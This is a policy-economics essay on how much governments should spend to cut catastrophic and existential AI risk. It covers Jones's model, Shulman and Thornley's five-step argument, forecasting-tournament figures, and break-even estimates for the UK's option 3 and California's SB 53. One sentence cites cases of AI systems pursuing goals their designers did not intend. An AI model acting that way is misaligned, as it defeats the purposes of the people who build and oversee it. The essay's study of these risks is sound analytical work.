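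Under the baseline's other assumptions, spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk passes about 2.4%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording. At 5%, optimal spending in the corrected model is 8.3% of GDP a year. So the case for very large spending depends much more on the probability than it appears to in the published results.

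Jones makes a smaller claim in the August slides that is easier to defend. He calls it straightforward to justify spending $100 billion a year, a third of 1% of GDP. Over ten years, that spending would break even if it lowered the chance of extinction by about 0.04 percentage points. His formula implies a reduction only about a quarter as large, but it is little guide to the effect of the first few billion dollars, which might pay for cheap and effective measures that nobody has tried yet.

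### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones got the idea from Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of the people it threatened. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back on work, travel and shopping to avoid it. If Americans accepted that loss to avoid a 0.3% risk, they might accept a similar one to avoid a risk from AI that many experts think is at least as large. Taken at face value, the same ratio would justify giving up about 13% of one year's GDP to avoid a 1% risk, or 1.3% a year for a decade.

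Jones does not rely heavily on the comparison. The pandemic was short, and nobody has shown that 4% of GDP was the right amount to lose. In 2020 he and two colleagues calculated that society would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid a death rate of 0.44%. In *Existential AI risk*, a comment on the paper, Chevalier (2025) also points out that people who stayed at home mainly protected themselves, while a country that pays for AI safety protects everyone, including countries that pay nothing.

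### Shulman and Thornley's argument

Some philosophers argue for preventing catastrophes on the grounds that extinction would cost humanity an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, think that this argument proves too much. If the loss of future generations outweighs almost everything else, a government should impose extreme costs on people today for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not stand for it. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies far more spending than now, in five steps:

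1. **The risk is significant.** They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk over the next century at 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. Together that is about 17% a century, or 1.85% a decade if the risk is constant. At least five people in nine would die, so an average American has about a 1% chance of dying this way in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.
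2. **Governments know of ways to reduce it.** These include better vaccines and protective equipment, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. The US could pay for all of them for a decade with less than $400 billion.
3. **The package would lower the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points** over the decade.
4. **The lives it saves are worth what other lives are worth.** They use $7 million, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range.
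5. **A government should fund measures whose benefits exceed their costs.**

The calculation counts only American lives. It also assumes that the government pays everything at the start and gets the whole benefit ten years later, discounted at 7% a year:

330 million × 0.055% = 181,500 lives
181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion
$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion.

About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Their share is worth $517 billion, which still exceeds the cost. Shulman and Thornley's best guess is that the package would lower the risk by 0.5 points. The benefits are more than 20 times the cost under that estimate, a 3% discount rate and the department's main value of $11.8 million.

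The third step has the least support. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine all the ways the world might be, given what we know, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This makes the claim vivid but adds no evidence for it. On their cautious assumptions, and counting only people now alive, the package needs to lower the risk by only 0.077 percentage points, or about 4% of the decade's risk, to break even.

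Of the itemised $320 billion, about $300 billion is for biological threats and $10 billion each for nuclear weapons and AI. The biological part has the best evidence, because a pandemic as damaging as Covid-19 comes about once a century. One estimate put Covid-19's cost to the US at $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of such a pandemic from 1% to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than those measures would cost. There is no such record for AI, but the $10 billion for AI would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 50,000, a far smaller reduction than the package as a whole would need.

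Shulman and Thornley also expect spending to reduce risk by around twenty times as much per dollar as in Jones's baseline. They expect $400 billion to remove at least 0.1 percentage points of risk. That explains why their package passes a cost-benefit test while optimal spending is zero in the corrected version of his model. They may well be right about the first few hundred billion, since governments were spending so little, but neither paper has the data to settle this.

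### What the forecasting tournament implies

In 2022, more than 200 people spent four months forecasting catastrophes in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on the risks, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting ordinary events. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The two groups disagreed widely about AI.

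The post *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* uses Shulman and Thornley's method to put a money value on reducing the risks that superforecasters estimated, valuing a life at $7 million and applying a discount rate of 3%. Its author admits not having checked the calculations. The post values a relative cut of 1% in the risk, for example from 0.73% to 0.7227%, which is much smaller than a cut of one percentage point. The last column below shows its results scaled up to the experts' forecasts.

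| AI risk | Superforecasters | Experts | Value to the US of a 1% cut, superforecasters | Value to the US of a 1% cut, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% | $0.2 billion | $7 billion |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% | $8.4 billion | $58 billion |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | $5.9 billion | $33 billion |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | $3.4 billion | $125 billion |
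| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | $10.5 billion | $83 billion |

Using the experts' forecast instead of the superforecasters' makes the same cut in AI risk worth seven times as much for a catastrophe by 2050, and 37 times as much for extinction. On the superforecasters' numbers, a 1% cut in nuclear risk by 2050 is worth $21 billion, well above the figure for AI, but if the experts are right about AI, reducing AI risk takes priority.

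The catastrophe rows are minimums because they assume that exactly 10% of people die. That is why the experts' value for extinction by 2050 is higher than their value for catastrophe, even though extinction is a kind of catastrophe.

Disagreement about the starting risk matters less if an analyst can estimate a measure's effect in percentage points. Lowering the risk by 0.01 percentage points saves the same number of expected lives whether it started at 0.73% or 5%. The forecasts then only limit how large the reduction can be. But most people find it easier to guess that a safety rule would prevent one disaster in fifty than to guess the reduction in percentage points, and the benefit estimated from that kind of guess is proportional to the starting risk.

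Even the superforecasters' estimate supports some spending. Spread over 28 years, $8.4 billion is about $300 million a year for a 1% cut in the risk. By comparison, Ord estimated that the world spent $10 million to $50 million on reducing existential risk from AI in 2020. But with an extinction risk of 0.03%, the optimal spending in Jones's model is zero, with or without the correction for time.

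### Probabilities without a track record

Nobody can check a forecast of extinction the way insurers check their forecasts of car accidents every year, and an estimate that changes the result by a factor of 37 is a weak basis for a budget. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, lists reasons to distrust the survey that Jones cites, including overconfidence and the effect of question framing. He also quotes critics who object that the people running it were already worried about extinction. Shulman and Thornley concede part of this, noting that researchers' answers in an earlier survey changed implausibly with small changes in wording.

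They reply that analysts have other evidence, such as near-misses, trends in AI capabilities and cases of systems pursuing goals their designers did not intend. They also say that the estimates need not be accurate, because it is often enough to know that the risk exceeds some low value. This argument works well for their own figure of $10 billion for AI, but much less well for spending several per cent of GDP.

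Forecasting records do not clearly favour the superforecasters either. They are good at questions that resolve within a year or two, and AI has repeatedly progressed faster than forecasters expected. Shulman and Thornley note that on two of four benchmarks, the best AI results in June 2022, just before the tournament, fell outside the range that forecasters had given a 90% chance ten months earlier. Someone who has no idea which group to trust should not simply pick the lower number. Giving each group equal weight puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at nearly 3%, about four times the superforecasters' figure.

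Lashkari's suggested alternative is to choose the policy that does best under the worst plausible probabilities. This does not necessarily favor spending more, because the worst case might be a high risk that money cannot reduce, and the spending would then be wasted.

### Small risks and the end of everyone

Economists derive the value of a statistical life from small risks, often around 1 in 10,000. Jones applies this value to a 1% risk, which is a hundred times larger. A worker who wants an extra $1,000 a year to accept a 1-in-10,000 risk may be unable to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk. Jones's model partly accounts for this, because giving up consumption hurts more as people have less left.

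Chevalier and Lashkari both question whether extinction is as bad as the sum of individual deaths. It could be less bad in one way, since no one would be left to grieve, or far worse, since it would also end everything people hope to leave behind.

Chevalier looks for an answer in what governments spend on asteroids. She estimates, generously, that the US has spent $3 billion on defending the planet, and guesses that this lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the American population within ten years by 0.0012 percentage points:

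$3 billion ÷ (340 million × 0.0012%) ≈ $0.75 million a life.

A figure of $0.75 million is a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for people who will be ten years older when the risk arrives. At the lower figure, Shulman and Thornley's package would be worth only about $70 billion on their cautious assumptions, and it would fail a cost-benefit test.

The asteroid figure is a price, though, and people often pay less for something than it is worth to them. If $3 billion was enough to halve the risk, the low cost per life may only mean that deflecting asteroids is cheap. The figure would show a low value of life only if the government could have bought more safety at a similar price and refused. Chevalier assumes that it could, but acknowledges that this may be wrong. She also suggests that the public may find very small probabilities hard to judge. In a 2023 poll, only 9% of Americans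 opposed asteroid defence as a task for NASA.

### The average and the last dollar

Shulman and Thornley compare the total benefit of their package with its total cost. A finance ministry would also want to know what each part adds. Suppose the best half of the package costs $200 billion and provides four fifths of the $646 billion benefit. The other half then costs $200 billion and provides only $129 billion, so the government should drop it, even though the package's total benefit exceeds its total cost.

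Shulman and Thornley give a reason to expect this pattern. Safer laboratories and early detection of pathogens might each halve the risk of an engineered pandemic. If that risk starts at 1%, the first measure adopted lowers it by 0.5 percentage points and the second by 0.25. The best defence of the package is that its assumptions are cautious. If it actually lowers the risk by 0.5 percentage points, the weaker half in this example is worth about $650 billion and easily passes a cost-benefit test.

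### Foreign and future lives

Most of these calculations count only American lives, although a catastrophe would kill people everywhere. If the US valued every life worldwide at $7 million, a 1% cut in the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2050 would be worth $217 billion instead of $8.4 billion, even using the superforecasters' estimates. Climate policy offers a precedent, since US agencies have included harm to foreigners in the social cost of carbon.

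Smaller countries have a harder time justifying such spending alone. Britain has about a fifth of America's population and values a life at roughly £2 million. On otherwise identical assumptions, the $400 billion package would be worth only about $50 billion to Britain. Shulman and Thornley propose that countries share the cost, so that measures too expensive for any one of them become worthwhile for all. Chevalier is doubtful, because countries can benefit from the added safety without paying for it. She estimates that the European Union spends about half as much per person as the US on asteroid defence, and that most countries spend almost nothing. The problem could be worse with AI, because a country that restrains its own developers may give others a reason to race ahead.

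Jones accounts for future people by adding one generation the size of the present one, which nearly doubles his published baseline. Shulman and Thornley would base spending on what citizens are willing to pay. If Americans would each pay $5 a year to protect humanity's long-term future, they argue, the government should spend $1.65 billion a year on it, for example on refuges where survivors could rebuild. There is some precedent for counting what people will pay on moral grounds. The Justice Department has counted what people without disabilities would pay to make buildings accessible to wheelchair users.

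### What a delay would cost

Jones's model treats income as fixed, so spending on safety does not slow AI down in the model. Lashkari doubts that safety spending can be separated from the pace of AI development, because most proposals for reducing the risk also affect that pace. In *i think we will be ok*, Gans argues that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow progress dramatically, and that this will not happen because AI is worth too much.

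If Gans is right, the calculation has to subtract the benefits that arrive late. In earlier work summarised in his slides, Jones asked what one-time risk of extinction people should accept in return for AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. On one standard assumption people would accept a 33% risk, but on more cautious assumptions, where extra consumption loses value faster, they would accept 2% or less. If AI also cured diseases and halved death rates, even cautious people would accept about 25%, because they value longer lives much more than extra goods.

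Counting the lives AI could save could change the result of assessing any measure that delays it. About 3 million Americans die each year. If advanced AI would halve that number, a one-year delay would lead to 1.5 million more deaths. Extinction would kill all 340 million Americans, so a one-year pause would have to lower the chance of extinction by at least 0.44 percentage points to save more American lives than it loses, on average. The threshold is lower if the assessment counts years of life, because most of the people who die in an ordinary year are old. It is also lower if AI takes decades to bring down death rates, or if the pause exempts medical AI.

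Gans overstates the conflict, since companies can test models, study how they work and guard them against theft without stopping development. Most of Shulman and Thornley's package would not slow AI. But where only a delay would work, the lives lost by waiting are not always enough reason to go ahead. Using a related model in *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner find that people would in some cases prefer never to develop transformative AI.

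## Testing actual AI rules against a catastrophic benefit

Economists and philosophers who put a value on reducing catastrophic risk mostly ask how much a country should spend on it in total. A minister or legislator deciding on one rule needs to know how much that rule would have to lower the chance of a catastrophe to be worth its cost. No government appears to have calculated this for an AI rule. Published figures allow a rough estimate for the strictest option in the UK's 2023 assessment and for California's SB 53, but both estimates are illustrative because they rest partly on assumptions that no official has endorsed.

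### The UK's option 3

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimated that option 3, a copy of the draft EU AI Act, would leave Britain £7,159 million worse off over ten years than option 2, the light-touch plan it preferred. British analysts convert deaths into money with the value of a prevented fatality, the UK's term for the value of a statistical life. Its official source is the Department for Transport's *TAG data book* (2018), last updated in November 2026. Coverdale (2026), in *greenbook*, the manual for an unofficial software package, gives the value as £2.153 million for 2024 and £1.958 million for 2018. A round £2 million suits the assessment, which uses 2019 prices:

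£7,159 million ÷ £2 million ≈ 3,600 deaths
3,600 ÷ 67 million people ≈ 1 in 19,000.

So option 3 would have been worth its extra cost if, over the ten years, it lowered the chance of losing the entire British population by 1 in 19,000 more than option 2 did. This assumes that:

- the catastrophe kills all 67 million people in the UK, and neither deaths abroad nor future generations count;
- option 3 has no other advantage over option 2, such as fewer accidents or less discrimination;
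- the department's costs are right, although it probably overstated those of option 3;
- a death prevented in year ten counts as much as one prevented today.

Dropping the last assumption makes a modest difference. If the disaster came in year ten, discounting at the assessment's rate of 3.5% would raise the break-even point to about 5,000 deaths, or 1 in 13,000. The size of the disaster matters far more. Option 3 would have to lower the chance of an event that kills 100,000 people by 3.6 percentage points. For an event that kills 10,000, it would need an implausibly large reduction of 36 points.

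Option 2 was itself £351 million worse than doing nothing. On the same assumptions, it would break even if it prevented about 176 deaths or reduced the chance of everyone dying by 1 in 380,000.

Oddly, the department's sums did already contain a number for catastrophe. According to HM Treasury's *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), the 3.5% discount rate consisted of 0.5% for impatience, 2% for expected growth in incomes and 1% for catastrophic risk. The possibility of disaster was therefore a reason to give future benefits less weight. Without that 1%, a £100 benefit ten years away would count as £78 instead of £71. (The allowance was never a forecast of extinction, since it also covered events such as wars and natural disasters.)

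The Treasury changed this in October 2026. According to Coverdale, the new formula lowers the discount rate by half a percentage point for the possibility of rare disasters and adds a full point as a separate risk premium, giving a rate of 3%. The Treasury also withdrew the special 1.5% rate for effects on life and health, which was still in the February edition of its guidance. A death prevented ten years from now therefore counts for about 14% less than it did under the 1.5% rate.

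### A rule that misses the danger

The break-even reduction of 1 in 19,000 depends only on the cost of option 3 and the population of Britain. A law unrelated to AI would have the same break-even point if it also cost £7,159 million. The reduction may sound easy to achieve, but the figure is not evidence that option 3 would achieve it.

Option 3 may have done little more than the lawnmower law to reduce the chance of extinction. The 2021 draft covered products with a specific intended purpose, so it might have missed general-purpose models. If option 3 had no effect on the chance of extinction, it could not be worth £7 billion as a way to prevent extinction, however highly we valued life. It could even have raised that chance, for example if regulators had assigned their few AI specialists to check recruitment tools.

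In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2050 at 0.03%, and experts put it at 1.1%. If ten years of spending on option 3 gave protection until 2050, which is a generous assumption, the option would have to remove 18% of the risk to break even on the superforecasters' estimate, or 0.5% on the experts'. Even a 0.5% reduction is a lot to expect, because the law might not cover the models that pose the risk.

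### SB 53 at its own threshold

SB 53 is a better test because California's legislature wrote it for frontier models and set the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage.

The legislature's analysts expected the safety parts of the law to cost the state a few million dollars a year, say $4 million. Nobody has published an estimate of what developers spend, so that figure has to come from elsewhere. The Future Society put the cost of complying with a stricter European draft at about €1.4 million for each of the largest models. If ten developers each release two such models a year, the total is roughly $30 million. Three cases cover a reasonable range:

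- **Low, $7 million a year.** Developers would do 90% of the work without the law, so it costs them $3 million.
- **Middle, $34 million a year.** All of the work is new.
- **High, $84 million a year.** All of the work is new, and once a year it leads a developer to delay a large model by almost three months, which costs about $50 million in tied-up investment.

The table shows how much SB 53 would have to lower the yearly chance of a disaster of each size to break even, if it affected only disasters of that size. The calculation uses a value of $10 million per death.

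| Size of the disaster | Low cost | Middle cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 deaths ($510 million) | 1 in 73 | 1 in 15 | 1 in 6 |
| $1 billion of damage | 1 in 143 | 1 in 29 | 1 in 12 |
| $100 billion of damage | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 2,900 | 1 in 1,200 |
| A million deaths ($10 trillion) | 1 in 1.4 million | 1 in 290,000 | 1 in 120,000 |

In the low-cost case, the law breaks even if it prevents a billion-dollar disaster every 143 years. In the high-cost case, it would have to prevent one every 12 years, which is hard to believe of a law that mostly requires developers to publish and report information. So unless the law is very cheap, the economic case for it has to rest on preventing disasters much larger than its threshold.

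A real law would affect disasters of every size at once, so an analyst should add the effects up:

benefit = Σ (reduction in the yearly chance of each disaster × its damage).

If SB 53 lowered the annual chance of a $1 billion disaster by 1 in 1,000, of a $100 billion disaster by 1 in 10,000, and of a million deaths by 1 in a million, the benefit would be $1 million + $10 million + $10 million = $21 million a year, valuing each life at $10 million. That would cover the low cost estimate but not the middle one. Nearly all of the benefit comes from the two larger disasters, for which there is the least evidence.

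The table includes damage wherever it occurs. About one in nine Americans lives in California, so if a disaster struck the whole country evenly and the state counted only its own residents' losses, the required reductions would be about nine times larger. But some of the costs would fall outside California, and an analyst who excludes losses outside the state should exclude those costs too.

### How much does a duty lower the risk?

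Both calculations give the reduction a rule must achieve to be worth having. Someone must also estimate the reduction it would actually achieve, which depends on what the rule makes people do.

| Duty | How it could prevent a disaster | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting plans and test results | Officials learn of a dangerous model in time to intervene | Reports that changed an official decision |
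| Evaluation | The developer finds a dangerous ability and fixes or withholds the model | Releases that changed after a bad result |
| Security | Thieves cannot copy a model and strip out its safeguards | Success rates of attempted thefts before and after the duty |
| Incident notice | Other developers fix a weakness before it causes serious harm | Time from a first incident to a fix across the industry |

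SB 53 relies mainly on developers disclosing information. In AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, supporters argue that governments need to know what developers' systems can do and how developers manage catastrophic risks, so that they can track those risks and respond. Responding is difficult because SB 53 never requires a developer to hold a model back. Preventing a disaster would usually require the developer to act voluntarily or another authority to use its existing powers.

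An analyst can break this down into steps and guess each one. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a $100 billion disaster involving a frontier model. A quarter of such disasters would follow an earlier incident that the law requires the developer to report. The developer recognises and reports it half the time, officials or other companies understand the warning in 40% of those cases, and they manage to prevent the disaster in 20% of the cases they understand:

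25% × 50% × 40% × 20% = 1%.

Incident notice would then remove 1% of the risk, which is worth $10 million a year, more than the low cost of SB 53 but less than the middle cost. Doubling each of the four guesses would make the benefit sixteen times larger, removing 16% of the risk for a value of $160 million a year, nearly twice the high cost. The exercise is still useful because it shows which step is weakest. In this example, giving someone the power to act on a warning would be the most likely way to improve the law.

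The effects of different duties also overlap. If evaluation and security would each remove 20% of the risk on their own, together they would remove 36%, because the second reduces only the risk that remains after the first. The assessment also has to exclude work that developers would do anyway from both the costs and the benefits.

As of 2026, there seems to be no published estimate of how many percentage points any of these duties takes off the chance of a catastrophe, and no full cost-benefit study of a specific frontier AI rule. Surveys have asked experts which safety measures they support or consider effective. But an expert who calls outside evaluation "very effective" might mean that it removes 5% of the risk or 50%, so the answers can't be used in a break-even calculation. A survey could ask for the percentage directly and ask about each step separately. The answers would still be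 guesses, but analysts could see how much the experts disagreed and on which steps.

### Who should ask

Agencies rarely start by asking which catastrophes they could prevent cheaply. Livermore, writing for the Institute for Law & AI in 2022, gives three reasons. First, the law often makes no agency responsible. He notes that none had taken the lead on advanced AI as the Environmental Protection Agency had on climate. Second, most potential victims are foreigners or people not yet born, who cannot vote. Third, people are bad at thinking about small probabilities. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of an asteroid strike seems negligible, but it amounts to about 5% over 50,000 years.

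His proposed Catastrophic Risk Review would have the White House office OIRA lead a government-wide search for measures whose benefits exceed their costs. The review would take public comments and consider research funding and new legislation as well as regulation. After clearing a backlog of neglected risks, it would move to regular updates. OIRA has taken the initiative before. Under George W. Bush, it sent agencies a dozen public "prompt letters", including one urging the Food and Drug Administration to go ahead with labels for trans fats. Under Barack Obama, agencies reviewed their existing rules and found several hundred changes expected to save billions of dollars.

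The review's staff would still have to guess how well each measure works, and Livermore's claim that many available measures would already pass a cost-benefit test depends on such guesses. But a central office, unlike a single agency, could check whether the risk reductions claimed for all the rules exceed the total risk. If the chance of extinction from AI by 2050 is 0.03%, at most five rules can each lower it by 1 in 19,000 (about 0.005 percentage points). If the chance is 1.1%, about 200 rules can.

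In January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to withdraw its 2023 guidance on cost-benefit analysis and restore the 2003 version, which still appears to be in force. The 2003 guidance recommends a break-even analysis when important benefits can't be quantified, so an agency could cite it to support calculations like those above. But the same order told agencies to offset the cost of new rules by repealing old ones. Only costs count toward this requirement, so even a very large benefit from preventing a catastrophe would not help a rule meet it. Rules on national security are exempt, and a rule on frontier models might well qualify.

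*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, also from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that AI will make some compliance tasks much cheaper, and that legislators could pass rules that take effect only once AI can largely automate compliance with them. If automation cut developers' costs in the middle case for SB 53 from $30 million to $6 million, the required reduction would fall by about 70%. Delaying a rule this way is attractive for paperwork, but a rule against catastrophes would not protect the public until models could do the compliance work, and models that capable may also be good enough to help with a weapon.

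### A blank or a weak number

The main argument against publishing such figures is that they can justify almost anything. Multiplying even a small probability by the death of everyone gives a large benefit, and readers who see "1 in 19,000" will tend to assume that a serious law must achieve at least that much. Opponents of a rule can use the same method. If option 3 had slowed the spread of medical AI and so caused another 3,600 deaths, the reduction it needed would double to about 1 in 9,400. Neither side could prove its number, and the debate would become about whose scenario was more frightening.

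Another objection is that British officials designed the value of a prevented fatality for small changes in risk. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) adds that it is not for emergencies or rescues. This objection has less force for option 3, because a reduction of 1 in 19,000 is a small change in risk for each person in Britain, like those that transport officials routinely price. However, the official value doesn't include any extra weight for everyone dying at once.

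US agencies also have little legal need to quantify a rule's benefits. *Could regulatory cost-benefit analysis stop frontier AI*, a 2024 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that courts seldom examine the substance of a cost-benefit analysis and mainly want a reason for each choice. One agency that wanted to collect data to help prevent a financial crisis explained that the benefits would be hard to quantify, and only described them. Cass Sunstein, who once ran OIRA, has speculated that courts would accept this even for a rule that cost $600 million. An agency that publishes a number has to defend every assumption behind it, so its lawyers will usually prefer to explain why it gave none. The post predates Trump's second term and its author stresses how uncertain its conclusions are, but the incentive it describes is real.

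A benefit left blank counts as zero in the total. In the UK assessment, lower risk adds nothing to option 3's £56.7 million of benefits. On ordinary safety, HM Treasury writes that leaving a risk to life out of an appraisal "would effectively treat human safety as having zero value". The same reasoning seems to apply when more people could die.

People who object to weak numbers also tend to object only to weak estimates of benefits. *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, from AEI, a think tank that generally favours free markets, used four language models to estimate what a different California bill, AB 1018, would cost. Their estimates were $2 million to $6 million per firm over ten years, and between billions and low trillions of dollars for the whole economy, a range AEI admits is very wide. A benefit estimate that varied by a factor of a thousand would probably not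 pass an official review, yet the British department published an estimated loss of £7.5 billion that depended on assumptions for which it had, in its own words, no evidence.

On balance, a break-even figure is better than no figure, provided the assessment leaves it out of the headline total and explains how the rule would work. Without that explanation, the figure for option 3 would have been worse than none, because it would have made a poorly aimed law look like a cheap way to reduce the risk of extinction.

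British guidance already has two ways of handling benefits that are hard to value in money. For defence, HM Treasury accepts that analysts cannot easily put a money value on peace, so they usually compare what different options cost to achieve the same result. Analysts of AI rules who did this would not have to value extinction, but they would still have to estimate how well each option works. For climate change, analysts test longer-lived projects against warming of 2°C and of 4°C, without giving either a probability. In 2023 the department could similarly have tested its options against one future in which AI stays about as dangerous as it was and another in which a public model can guide a novice through making a pandemic virus. For the second future, its analysts would have had to identify a clause of option 3 that would stop the virus, and they would have struggled to find one.
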